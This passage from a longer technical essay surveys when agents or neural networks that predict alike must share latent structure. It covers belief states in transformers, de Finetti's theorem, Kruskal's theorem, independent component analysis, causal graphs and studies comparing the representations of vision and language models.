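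The regression recovered these beliefs from all the layers together, but not from any single layer. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched distances between the optimal beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit, but matched distances between next-token forecasts with an R² of only 0.31. This is good evidence that the network distinguishes pasts that differ only in what they imply about tokens after the next one. Those distinctions can disappear by the final layer, which only has to forecast the next token.

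The linear relationship is a separate discovery, because the causal-state theorem implies only that some function recovers the causal state from an optimal memory, and that function could be very complicated. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

The regressions also do not show how the network computes the beliefs. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions. They found evidence that attention carries out a partial form of Bayesian updating on many positions in parallel. They added this constraint to the equations for optimal prediction and could then predict the geometry of the activations in detail.

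### Data with no finite hidden Markov model

A belief about hidden states consists of probabilities, so none of its numbers can be negative. A *generalised* hidden Markov model uses the same updating formula, but only its output probabilities must be non-negative. Some processes have a small model of this kind but no finite hidden Markov model.

In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained networks on two such processes. In the Bloch Walk, repeated measurements of a single quantum bit generate the tokens, and the beliefs are points in a disc. The Moon process has no finite quantum model, but it has a three-dimensional generalised model.

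After training, the researchers mapped the activations linearly to the beliefs of the smallest generalised model, then compared the similarities between pairs of recovered beliefs with those between the original pairs. The R² was between 0.99 and 1.00 for both transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. It was between 0.36 and 0.56 for the beliefs of a classical approximation based on only the last three tokens.

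The networks ran on ordinary computers, and "quantum" describes only the geometry of their activations. The poor classical fit rules out only one approximation, and another might fit better. But the result shows that very different hidden variables can explain the same process. One physicist could explain the Bloch Walk with a quantum bit and another with an infinite set of classical states, and if both predicted optimally from past tokens, their memories would determine the same causal states.

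A network can handle infinitely many causal states partly because it stores real numbers, so the number of dimensions can matter more than the number of states. For the simple nonunifilar source, a single number, the probability of B, distinguishes every causal state.

Predictors can also arrange those dimensions differently. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton et al., 2026) combined five independent processes into a single stream with 432 different tokens. A joint belief about all five can vary in 3^5 − 1 = 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs hold the same information in only 5 × 2 = 10. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in activations, compared with 135 for the joint representation.

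The researchers then replaced some tokens at random. This noise makes the optimal beliefs about the five processes depend on one another, so tracking them separately makes the forecasts worse. The networks still settled into about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. When the noise was strong, they later used more dimensions and recovered some of the missing information. A partly trained network can therefore lack part of the causal state, and which part depends on how networks learn.

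### Large language models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for belief states in networks trained on ordinary text. They gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of which they designed for the study. The language models had to work out the pattern from the sequence itself. For each combination of language model and process, linear regression on the best layer recovered the optimal beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

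These figures overstate the evidence somewhat. For most types of process, activations also gave a surprisingly high R² on control sequences in which each letter was independent or depended only on the one before. The forecasts were also not optimal. Those of the main model, Qwen3.5-9B, were typically about as accurate as forecasts from only the last three to five letters. The stronger evidence is that, for two of the four families of processes, the activations predicted the beliefs better than the true next-letter probabilities did.

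Balcells and colleagues also changed the activations to match a different belief. The forecasts moved towards those implied by that belief, but did not when a random belief was inserted. Every belief includes a forecast of the next letter, and changing that part alone might have been enough to shift the forecasts. The experiments therefore do not show whether the models use the rest of the belief for later forecasts.

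*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses text closer to ordinary language. A hidden variable with eight states steered one model as it wrote text, and a second model learned from that text. The second model's activations contained a noisier version of an optimal observer's belief about the variable. Much of this match came from recognising the current state from the text alone. A control model that had seen all eight states equally often, but had not learned how one leads to the next, had an R² only about 0.08 lower.

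## Extra assumptions that leave only one latent structure

The results so far put few limits on how Bob explains what he observes. Statisticians usually restrict both agents' models instead, by assuming that every latent has a certain form. They then ask how many models of that form fit the same predictive distribution. If those models differ only by a specified class of changes, such as relabelling, the model is identifiable up to those changes.

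The changes to the latents that remain possible can be large or small. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) distinguishes *subspace* identifiability, where one agent's latents as a group are an invertible function of the other's, from *component-wise* identifiability, where each latent matches a single latent of the other agent. The rotated ability factors in the earlier two-test example match only as a pair.

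### Results whose order does not matter

A sequence is **exchangeable** for an agent who gives every reordering of the same results the same probability. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that anyone with an endless exchangeable sequence of heads and tails predicts exactly like someone who is unsure of a coin's bias. In the form given by Mijoule, Peccati and Swan (2016), in *On the rate of convergence in de Finetti's representation theorem*, there is one and only one probability distribution μ over the numbers from 0 to 1 such that

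P(x1, ..., xn) = ∫ θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k) dμ(θ)

for every n and every sequence of n results with k heads.

The proportion of heads also converges with probability 1, and μ is the agent's distribution for its limit. Fernández and Fernández (2021), in *Some arithmetic properties of Pólya's urn*, work out μ for an urn that starts with *a* black balls and *b* white balls. The density of μ is proportional to θ^(a − 1) (1 − θ)^(b − 1), which is constant for Bob's urn because it starts with one ball of each type.

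Because μ is unique, Bob's distribution for the limit had to be the same as Alice's uniform prior for the bias p. They can still disagree about whether that number causes every toss, as Alice thinks, or is a by-product of which balls happened to come out early, as Bob thinks. *Predictive distributions that mimic frequencies over a restricted subdomain* (2019) describes μ as a person's initial opinion about the relative frequency in an arbitrarily long series, which both of them can accept.

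Alice can rely on this theorem without knowing anything about Bob's latents. Exchangeability is a property of the predictive distribution, so if her distribution is exchangeable, then so is that of anyone who makes the same predictions.

The theorem requires an infinite sequence. Suppose someone draws both balls, without replacement, from an urn with one black ball and one white. The orders black-white and white-black each have probability 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable. But no μ fits them, because two blacks have probability 0, which would require θ to be 0, and two whites also have probability 0, which would require θ to be 1.

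Agreement about a few tosses also doesn't determine μ. Carol thinks the coin's bias is either 0.211 or 0.789, with equal probability. She gives the same probability as Alice to every sequence of up to three tosses, because the averages of θ, θ² and θ³ are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 for both of them. They first disagree at four tosses, where Alice gives four heads in a row a probability of 0.2 and Carol gives it 0.194.

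Exchangeability is also easy to lose. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* remarks that the exchangeability of Pólya's urn "appears to be a stroke of luck". Suppose the chance of drawing a colour were proportional to the *square* of its number of balls. Then heads, heads, tails would have probability 1/2 × 4/5 × 1/10 = 0.04, while heads, tails, heads would have probability 1/2 × 1/5 × 1/2 = 0.05.

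### Three views of a hidden class

Suppose both agents assume that each case belongs to one of r hidden classes, and that the observables, or *views*, are independent given the class. For example, a doctor might explain several test results by whether the patient has a disease.

Two views are not enough to determine such a model. With two classes and two yes-or-no views, the model has 5 parameters: the size of one class, and the chance of "yes" for each view in each class. The predictive distribution has only 3 free probabilities, because its four probabilities must sum to 1. Adding a third yes-or-no view raises both counts to 7.

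In the noisy-copy example, X1 and X2 were fair bits that matched 90% of the time, and an agent could explain them by X1, by X2, or by a hidden bit that each copies with a 5.3% chance of error. If we add X3, a third copy of the hidden bit with the same error rate, then when X1 is 1, X2 and X3 each have a 90% chance of being 1. If they were independent given X1, both would be 1 with probability 0.81, but the actual probability is 0.85. So X1 doesn't fully explain the dependence between X2 and X3, and by the same calculation X2 doesn't fully explain the dependence between X1 and X3.

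The third view helps because one class is more common among cases with X3 = 1 than among cases with X3 = 0, while X1 and X2 depend on the class in the same way in both groups. Many two-class splits fit a single table of X1 and X2, but only one fits both groups' tables at once.

Joseph Kruskal's theorem from the 1970s gives the general condition, which Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, apply to a wide range of models. For each view, list the probabilities of its values in each class, one row per class. The view's Kruskal rank is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent. If every class has positive probability and

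I1 + I2 + I3 ≥ 2r + 2,

the predictive distribution fixes all the parameters, up to the names of the classes. For two classes, this means only that each of the three views must be at least somewhat more likely to give a certain value in one class than in the other.

When there are more than three views, Allman and colleagues combine them into three groups. They prove that 2⌈log2 r⌉ + 1 yes-or-no views are enough for r classes, so five are enough for four classes. The result is *generic*, meaning that it can fail only for a set of parameter values with volume 0. Having fewer parameters than free probabilities does not guarantee that only one parameter setting fits. Three classes with four yes-or-no views give 14 parameters and 15 free probabilities, but infinitely many parameter settings typically give the same predictions.

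The same approach covers hidden Markov models with a known number of states. One of the exceptions is a model like Bob's for the even process, which splits a state into two that make identical forecasts.

The number of classes is part of the assumption. Three tosses of one coin are three views of its bias. Carol's two biases are the only two-class explanation of Alice's probabilities for those tosses, but Alice's explanation uses a continuous range of biases. So Carol can't conclude from Kruskal's theorem that Alice believes the bias is either 0.211 or 0.789.

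Even when both agents use two classes, the theorem determines their models but not the class of each case. In the example with three noisy copies, the views disagree 15% of the time, and the majority is then right with probability 0.947. Alice and Bob assign the same probability to each class, but Alice's hidden bit need not be a function of Bob's. On average, 0.047 bits of uncertainty about Alice's bit remain after seeing all three views.

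### Independent sources that are not normal

Rotating Alice's ability factors left them independent only because they were normally distributed. Suppose instead that verbal and numerical ability are each either high (+1) or low (−1), independently and with equal probability, and that the two test scores are weighted sums of them with no noise. Bob's rotated factors are the sum and the difference of the two abilities, each divided by √2. For every student, exactly one of these factors is 0: the difference if the abilities are equal, or the sum if they are opposite. So Bob's factors depend on each other, and he has to give up the rotation if he requires independent factors.

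In 1994, Pierre Comon turned this observation into the central theorem of **independent component analysis** (ICA). The observables are x = As, where s is a list of independent sources and A is an invertible matrix of weights. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) states the theorem that any two such models of the same data have the same sources up to order, scale and a constant shift, provided at most one source is normally distributed. If both agents give every source a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their sources can differ only in order and sign.

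*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives a short proof for sources with smooth densities. Once the sources are standardised, Alice's and Bob's can differ only by a rotation or reflection, R.

1. Bob's sources are independent, so the logarithm of their joint density is a sum of functions of one source each, and its mixed second derivatives are all 0.
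2. Written in terms of Alice's sources, this means that RᵀDR is diagonal, where D is a diagonal matrix of the second derivatives of her sources' log densities.
3. For a normal source, the second derivative is constant. If all the sources are normal, D is a multiple of the identity matrix and every R passes.
4. If at most one source is normal, there are points where the entries of D all differ. An R that keeps the matrix diagonal there can only reorder the axes or reverse their signs.

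Mixtures of independent sources also look more normal than the sources themselves, so an analyst can find the sources by searching for the combinations of scores that look least normal. The average fourth power is 1 for each of Alice's abilities and 2 for each of Bob's factors, compared with 3 for a normal variable with the same variance.

This is component-wise agreement, and with no noise it extends to the values themselves. If both agents accept the assumptions, Alice can read verbal ability from one of Bob's factors, although she may need to reverse its sign. But independence is a strong assumption for abilities. If good schooling raises both abilities, the sources that the two agents share might be schooling and some other influence, neither of which corresponds to verbal ability. Or there may be no independent sources, in which case the assumption will be inconsistent with the scores.

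### Curved mixing

If the observables can be any smooth, invertible function of the sources, assuming that the sources are independent does almost nothing to identify them. Georges Darmois gave the basic construction in 1952. For example, we can replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. This percentile is uniformly distributed at every height, so it is independent of height, and height and percentile together determine weight. Alice can therefore use height and this percentile as her independent sources. Bob can start from weight and use the percentile of height among people of the same weight. Someone else could start from body mass index.

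Assuming non-normal sources doesn't help, because an agent can stretch each source to have any distribution. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen generalised the construction in 1999.

Machine learning researchers hoped to get round this problem in practice by training networks to find "disentangled" latents, each tracking one factor of an image, such as the position or colour of an object. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the images alone cannot guarantee that a network will find such latents. For any two or more independent latents with a density, infinitely many invertible changes preserve their joint distribution while making every new latent depend on every old one. For example, an agent can transform each latent into a standard normal variable, rotate them all together,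 then undo the first transformation.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 networks, using six methods on seven sets of images with known factors. The random starting point and the settings seemed to affect the results more than the choice of method. Some networks separated the factors well, but the researchers found no way to identify those networks without labels for the true factors.

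One remedy is to restrict the function that maps latents to observations. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) requires small changes in different latents to move the observation in perpendicular directions. Independent latents are then determined except for their order and a separate stretching of each, although normally distributed latents can still be rotated.

The more common remedy is to observe another variable, such as a student's school, that changes the distribution of the latents. Suppose verbal and numerical ability are normal with variance 1 in one school, but verbal ability has variance 4 in another. Bob's rotated factors are independent in the first school but have a correlation of −0.6 in the second. If both agents assume that the factors are independent within every school, they rule out Bob's rotation.

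Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, proved that such variation can be enough even for curved mixing. Their theorem has these main assumptions:

- The agents observe an extra variable, such as the school, the time or a class label.
- Given this variable, the n latents are independent, and each has a distribution from a standard family with k adjustable parameters.
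- The extra variable takes at least nk + 1 values, across which the parameters vary in sufficiently different ways.
- The function from latents to noiseless observations is the same throughout, and never gives two latent values the same result.

For two normal abilities whose means and variances both vary between schools, the theorem requires at least five schools. Under mild further conditions, the latents are then unique up to their order and a separate transformation of each. That transformation can lose information. If only the variances differ between schools, the agents may share just the square of each ability, which shows how far a student is from average but not in which direction. If only the means of normal latents differ, the agents' latents can still differ by a rotation, because the distribution of abilities is round in every school.

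Khemakhem and colleagues tested their method in a simulation with five latents and 40 conditions. The latents it recovered had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while three methods that ignored the extra variable failed. The published paper also claimed a result for discrete observations, but the researchers withdrew that claim after finding an error in the proof, so the theorem does not cover yes-or-no data like the coin's.

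The order of observations can also rule out alternative latent structures. If each source depends on its own past but not on the other sources' pasts, independence must hold at every time lag. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that this imposes many more constraints than Darmois's construction can satisfy.

Recent work relaxes the assumptions about the latents' distributions. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, show that hidden concepts can be identified from sufficiently diverse classes of observations without assuming a particular family of distributions or functions. If the classes are diverse enough for only some of the concepts, comparing a few classes can still identify those concepts. Squires (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, reduces the proof of such results to finding the intersection of two sets.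 Xi and Bloem-Reddy's theorem has the same form, since a change of latents must be possible for both the generators and the latent distributions.

These theorems all assume that the latents change between conditions while the mixing stays the same. If the second school also marked its tests differently, two agents who ignored this could agree on latents that partly described the marking.

### Which variable is the cause?

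Two dogs, Rex and Fido, each bark on half of all nights, and on 90% of nights they both bark or both stay quiet. Alice thinks Rex sets off Fido, while Bob thinks Fido sets off Rex. Both give a probability of 1/2 × 0.9 = 0.45 to the two dogs barking on the same night, and they agree on the probability of every other outcome too. But if someone takes Rex away for a night, Alice gives Fido a 10% chance of barking, and Bob gives him 50%.

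Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl determined in 1990 how far this ambiguity goes when there are no hidden common causes. In a causal graph of this kind, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, and following the arrows never leads back to the same variable. Two such graphs imply the same conditional independences if and only if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same *colliders*. A collider is a variable with arrows coming in from two others that are not linked to each other.

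For example, if X causes Y and Y causes Z, then X and Z are independent given Y. The same is true if both arrows are reversed, or if Y causes both X and Z. If X and Z both cause Y, making Y a collider, they are independent without conditioning on Y but generally dependent given Y. Agents can therefore disagree about which of the first three graphs is right, but observations can distinguish the collider graph from those three.

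This result compares what the graphs imply, so agents with the same predictions might still have different graphs if their predictions include an independence that a graph does not imply. In an earlier example, X1 and X2 were fair bits and X3 recorded whether they differed. Alice can say that X1 and X2 cause X3, and Bob can say that X1 and X3 cause X2, so they disagree about which variables are directly linked. The example depends on the bits being exactly fair. If X1 and X2 each had a 60% chance of being 1, X1 and X3 would be dependent, and Bob would need an extra arrow between them. Researchers usually rule out such coincidences by assuming *faithfulness*, which means that the graph implies every independence in the data.

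Stronger assumptions can reveal the direction of a causal arrow. If each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus independent, non-normal noise, the noise terms are the sources in an ICA model. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain how, if the causal graph has no loops, each source can be matched to its variable, which gives the direction of the arrows. With normal noise, both directions fit equally well.

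Data from several settings can also help. Suppose that on another street, the first dog barks on 90% of nights and the second still matches it 90% of the time. Alice can say that the second dog responds to the first in the same way on both streets. Bob has to say that the first dog's response to the second changed as well, because on nights when the second dog was quiet, the first barked 10% of the time on the old street and 50% on the new one.

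*Causal de Finetti* (Guo, Tóth and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument precise for exchangeable pairs of observations. If past values of Y don't help an agent predict the next X once it knows the past values of X, then the agent predicts as if there were two independent latents, one governing X and the other governing how Y responds to X. For the dogs on a new street, Fido's record doesn't improve Alice's forecast for Rex once she knows Rex's record, but Rex's record does improve her forecast for Fido, even if she knows Fido's.

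Guo and colleagues prove that this asymmetry identifies the whole graph if faithfulness holds and there are no hidden common causes. The asymmetry's causal meaning depends on the principle that a cause and how the effect responds to it vary independently. The principle fails if people on noisy streets buy both louder and more excitable dogs.

### What agents that cope with interventions must represent

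An agent can forecast well on undisturbed nights without knowing which dog is the cause. Fewer internal models will work if it must also do well when someone interferes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that a causal model can be recovered from such an agent's decisions.

Their method finds the probability at which an agent changes its bet. Suppose the agent bets on whether Fido will bark, knowing that someone will make him bark with probability q and will otherwise keep Rex quiet. For Alice, the chance of a bark is q + 0.1(1 − q), so she starts betting on a bark when q passes 4/9. For Bob, it is q + 0.5(1 − q), so he bets on a bark for any q above 0. An observer can therefore work out from the bets alone how likely each of them thinks Fido would be to bark if Rex were kept quiet.

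Richens and Everitt generalise this to almost all decision problems in which the best choice depends on the environment but does not affect it. Suppose an agent chooses optimally after every *local intervention*, a change made to one variable regardless of the values of the others, and after every random mixture of such changes. Its choices are then enough to identify the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect its success. If the agent falls slightly short of the best result, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missed.

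So two agents that handle all these interventions optimally must have the same causal model in this sense, even if one is a network that nobody designed to have a causal model. But this requirement is very strong, because the interventions cover every relevant variable in the environment, including any the agent never observes, and the agent must respond correctly without further training. An agent that handles only the changes it is likely to encounter may represent much less of the environment's causal structure.

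Other results cover agents whose actions change their surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can see the full state of its environment and pursue goals with up to n steps. An observer asks it to choose between bringing about a certain transition at most k times in n attempts and bringing it about more than k times. The value of k at which its choice switches gives an estimate of the transition's probability P. If the agent always achieves at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible success rate, the error is at most

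√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.075. For agents that pursue only immediate goals, Richens and colleagues prove that even optimal choices set no useful limit on the probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to succeed.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, extends this to agents that act partly at random and do well only on average, and shows that they can still disagree about the causes within a state, because the probabilities of moving from one state to the next don't always determine those causes. For example, if a single state records whether both dogs barked that night, an agent can know all the transition probabilities without knowing which dog set off the other.

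*Counterfactuals* also remain undetermined. Suppose half of patients recover whether or not they all get a treatment. Alice thinks the treatment does nothing, so the same patients would recover either way. Bob thinks it cures everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and stops everyone else from recovering. No experiment can distinguish their models, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment.

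When agents see only part of the state, different hidden processes can lead to the same success on every goal up to a given length. Nayebi proves that good performance then requires a memory that separates histories with clearly different consequences. If two agents have vanishingly small losses and remember nothing unnecessary, their memories make the same decision-relevant distinctions, up to relabelling. This resembles the result for causal states, except that the tasks determine which distinctions count, so both agents may lack a distinction that no task tests.

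### What could justify the assumptions

Alice and Bob can test some of these assumptions against data. A model with two classes and three yes-or-no views has as many parameters as there are free probabilities, but some data still rule it out. For example, it cannot fit three views if every pair is negatively correlated. With a fourth view, the model has only 9 parameters for 15 free probabilities, so it fits almost none of the possible distributions. Noiseless test scores can also rule out linear ICA, which fails if no rotation of the standardised scores makes them independent.

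Passing a test of an assumption shows only that some model that satisfies the assumption fits the data, not that Bob uses such a model. Height and weight can pass every test of a model with two independent sources, because Darmois's construction can always express them as functions of two such sources. Bob's sources may still differ from Alice's. If agents adopt an assumption only because it gives a unique answer, their agreement is no more informative than that of two statisticians who both choose varimax.

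Interventions offer a better justification, because they add to what the agents can observe. Alice and Bob agreed about Rex and Fido only on nights when nobody interfered. They can disagree about what will happen if Rex is taken away, as they could about the reading of a second thermometer in the room, and the result is evidence about which of them is right. For abilities, diseases and many other hidden variables, nobody knows how to change them without affecting other things, so the agents have to rely on assumptions about form.

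These guarantees therefore require Alice to know more about Bob than natural latents do. To recover a natural latent, she only needs to know that his latent accounts for the connection between the parts of the observables. Kruskal's theorem also requires her to know how many classes he allows, and Comon's requires her to know that his sources are independent and that he mixes them linearly.

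## Whether neural networks that predict alike share representations

Researchers can train two neural networks separately, then compare their predictions and representations for the same inputs. A network's **representation** of an input is the list of numbers that the input produces at some layer. If Alice's and Bob's models are networks, these lists are the obvious place to look for their latents.

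### Equal predictions and the last layer

Most language models end with the same calculation. The last layer turns the text so far, x, into a list of M numbers, f(x). Each possible next token y has its own list of M numbers, g(y). The model scores y by the dot product f(x) · g(y), which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A step called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

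P(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / (sum of exp(f(x) · g(y′)) over all tokens y′).

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two models of this form make the same predictions, their last-layer representations differ only by a linear map. The proof compares each token with a fixed reference token y0. Dividing the two probabilities cancels the sum, so

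log(P(y | x) / P(y0 | x)) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y0)).

The left-hand side contains only predictions, so it is the same for Alice's model and Bob's. Their right-hand sides must therefore be equal for every token. Take M tokens and put the differences g(y) − g(y0) into the columns of a matrix, L_A for Alice and L_B for Bob. The M equations become L_Aᵀ f_A(x) = L_Bᵀ f_B(x). If both matrices are invertible, then

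f_A(x) = (L_Aᵀ)⁻¹ L_Bᵀ f_B(x),

and the same matrix works for every x.

For example, suppose the only tokens are "cat", "dog" and "ship", with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 after some text. With "cat" as the reference, the log odds are 0.693 for "dog" and 1.386 for "ship". If Alice's differences are (1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "ship", her representation must be (0.693, 1.386). If Bob's differences are (1, 1) and (0, 1), his must be (−0.693, 1.386). Alice's first number is always the sum of Bob's two, and her second is the same as his.

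The requirement that the matrices be invertible is called the *diversity condition*. It holds only if there are at least M + 1 tokens whose lists differ in M independent directions. Language models usually have far more tokens than dimensions, but a classifier with ten classes can meet the condition only if its last layer has at most nine dimensions. Emanuele Marconato and colleagues have since shown that a looser "extended-linear" correspondence remains without the condition.

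The theorem covers many kinds of model, including GPT-2, GPT-3 and most image classifiers, but it implies less about latents than it seems to. As the example shows, the last layer is the next-token forecast in another form, and Alice and Bob already agreed on that forecast. The last layer can lack distinctions that matter only for later tokens, as in the earlier experiment with belief states, and the theorem does not cover the layers before it.

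*I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) assumes that hidden concepts with finitely many values generate the text. If the context and the next token together nearly determine the concepts, and some further conditions hold, the last layer is approximately a linear function of the logarithms of the concepts' posterior probabilities. One of those conditions is that certain tokens barely change the probabilities of the concepts.

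This shows how a network that only predicts tokens could come to encode concepts, but it may not encode all of them. Each combination of concept values has its own posterior probability, so 20 yes-or-no concepts have about a million such probabilities. A last layer with a few thousand dimensions need not determine them all. The result also assumes that the text arose from such concepts.

### When the predictions are only close

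No two trained networks make exactly the same predictions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) that the linear match between representations can fail completely even when the KL divergence between the predictions is as small as we like.

The construction is easiest to picture with a two-dimensional last layer. Each label has an arrow g(y) of length ρ that points from the centre in its own direction. The inputs' representations form clusters, each closest in direction to the arrow for its correct label. The second model reassigns the same arrows among the labels, and each cluster moves with its label. Every input keeps its angle to the correct label's arrow but has new neighbours. Lengthening the arrows makes both models more confident in the correct label, so the KL divergence between their predictions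 approaches 0 while the clusters stay where they are.

The models still differ on improbable labels. Suppose that for one photo, Alice's model gives "cat" a probability of 0.999, "dog" almost all the rest, and "truck" one in a million. Bob's model swaps the figures for "dog" and "truck". The KL divergence is only about 0.01 bits, but Alice's model gives "dog" 999 times the probability of "truck", and Bob's does the reverse. The proof of the linear match uses these ratios and gives them as much weight as the ratios for likely labels.

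When Nielsen and colleagues increased ρ from 3 to 18 in a simulation, the KL divergence between the models' predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average canonical correlation between their representations never rose above 0.001. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear match.

Total variation distance revealed the disagreement in the tiny mixtures example, but here it is only about 0.001 for the photo. Alice also loses less than in that example. She no longer has a guarantee that a linear map will convert Bob's representation into hers, but a nonlinear function relates the two, so she may still be able to work hers out from his.

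The guarantee does hold for a stricter distance, which Nielsen and colleagues call the **log-likelihood variance distance**. For each label, it divides each model's log-probabilities by the standard deviation, across inputs, of that label's log odds against a reference label. It then takes the standard deviation across inputs of the difference between the two models' results. A similar comparison exchanges the roles of labels and inputs, and the distance is the largest value from either comparison. Two more terms with a tiny weight make it a true distance. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε, on a scale where 0 means that they match up to rotation and rescaling.

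The scale ends at 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M). For a last layer with 4,096 dimensions, ε would have to be below about 0.00012. The models would also have to agree closely on the log-probabilities of nearly every token, including tokens that almost never occur in that context. Ordinary training constrains the log-probabilities of such unlikely tokens very little.

Nielsen and colleagues also trained image classifiers with two-dimensional last layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. Two runs had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one run and between automobiles and horses in the other. The canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55. This pair shows that equally accurate networks can have different representations. It does not show that networks with nearly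 equal predictions can, because the KL divergence between the two runs was about 1.1.

Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks of each of several widths to classify points in a plane. The wider networks' predictions were closer to one another, by the stricter distance, and their representations were more similar. Roeder and colleagues likewise report that representations come closer to a linear match with more data, larger networks and longer training. Closeness in KL divergence doesn't guarantee similar representations, so the similarity must partly reflect which solutions training tends to find.

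### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different designs, training data and objectives are converging on one statistical model of reality, even if some process images and others text. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what we perceive.

They measure similarity by comparing *nearest neighbours*. For each item in a collection, they find the k items with the closest representations in one network, do the same in the other, and calculate the fraction of the k neighbours that appear in both lists. The score is the average of this fraction over all items, from 0 to 1.

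They first compared 78 vision models on photos of places. Models that solved more tasks in a separate benchmark were more similar to one another. They then compared language models with vision models by giving the vision models images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. Better language models tended to match the vision models more closely, but the scores reached only 0.16.

The collection had 1,024 pairs and k was 10, so a score of 0.16 means the networks shared an average of 1.6 of each item's 10 neighbours. Unrelated networks would share about 0.1 neighbours per item. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the score indicates strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

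They also give a theoretical argument. Suppose the world consists of discrete events, and that images and text each record every event without loss, so that each event has exactly one image and one description. Some networks learn by distinguishing observations that occur close together from random pairs. With ideal training, the dot product of two representations becomes

log(P(a and b occur together) / (P(a) × P(b))) + a constant.

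Replacing every image with its description changes none of these probabilities, so the vision and language networks will have the same dot products, up to the constant. For example, Huh and colleagues found roughly the same layout of colours whether they based it on which colours appear together in images or on a language model's training text.

The argument assumes away most of the difference between images and text. A caption rarely gives the exact pose of a car, and no photo shows what it means to believe in freedom of speech. Huh and colleagues accept this and suggest that the information that images and text share limits how similar their representations can be. In their test, longer and more detailed captions raised the similarity scores.

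### How much of the similarity survives

Some similarity measures give high scores to unrelated networks. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) attribute this to the networks' width and depth. Wide networks can have representations with many dimensions compared with the number of items, which raises scores based on overall correlations by chance. Some representations in the paper had eight times as many dimensions as items. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score.

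Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions among the images and repeating the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. A corrected score is above 0 only if the original score exceeds a threshold that about 5% of shuffled scores pass.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the similarity score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for centred kernel alignment (CKA), a standard measure of overall similarity. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which items are close to each other but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

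Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. With only 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% and may not be very similar to the item itself. In a larger collection, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection to 15 million items, the score for a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the method did not cause the drop. The vision-language score stayed steady only if k remained 1% of the collection. This is strong evidence that networks trained on images and networks trained on text learn similar broad categories but different fine detail.

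They also tested whether newer language models continue the upward trend, using 55 models in all. The similarity levelled off on tests of reasoning and knowledge, but the trend partly continued on two measures closer to next-word prediction.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these studies, separates two questions that earlier comparisons mixed together. One is whether the items are near or far apart, and the other is whether the networks must agree on relationships or on actual distances. For each network, the study links all the items into a tree with the smallest total length, then counts the links that two networks' trees share. This count depends on the arrangement of the whole collection but does not compare the lengths of the links.

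After the correction for chance, all 204 pairs of models had significantly similar trees, and more capable models had more similar ones. You et al. then gave less weight to a shared link if its relative length differed between the networks. When a difference of about 1% reduced a link's weight to 37%, the scores for both trees and nearest neighbours fell to under 6% of their original values. The trend with model size also flattened, which is better evidence than the lower scores because a stricter requirement is bound to lower them. The trees connect the same 1,024 images and captions as before, so Koepke et al.'s objection about coarse categories may also apply to them.

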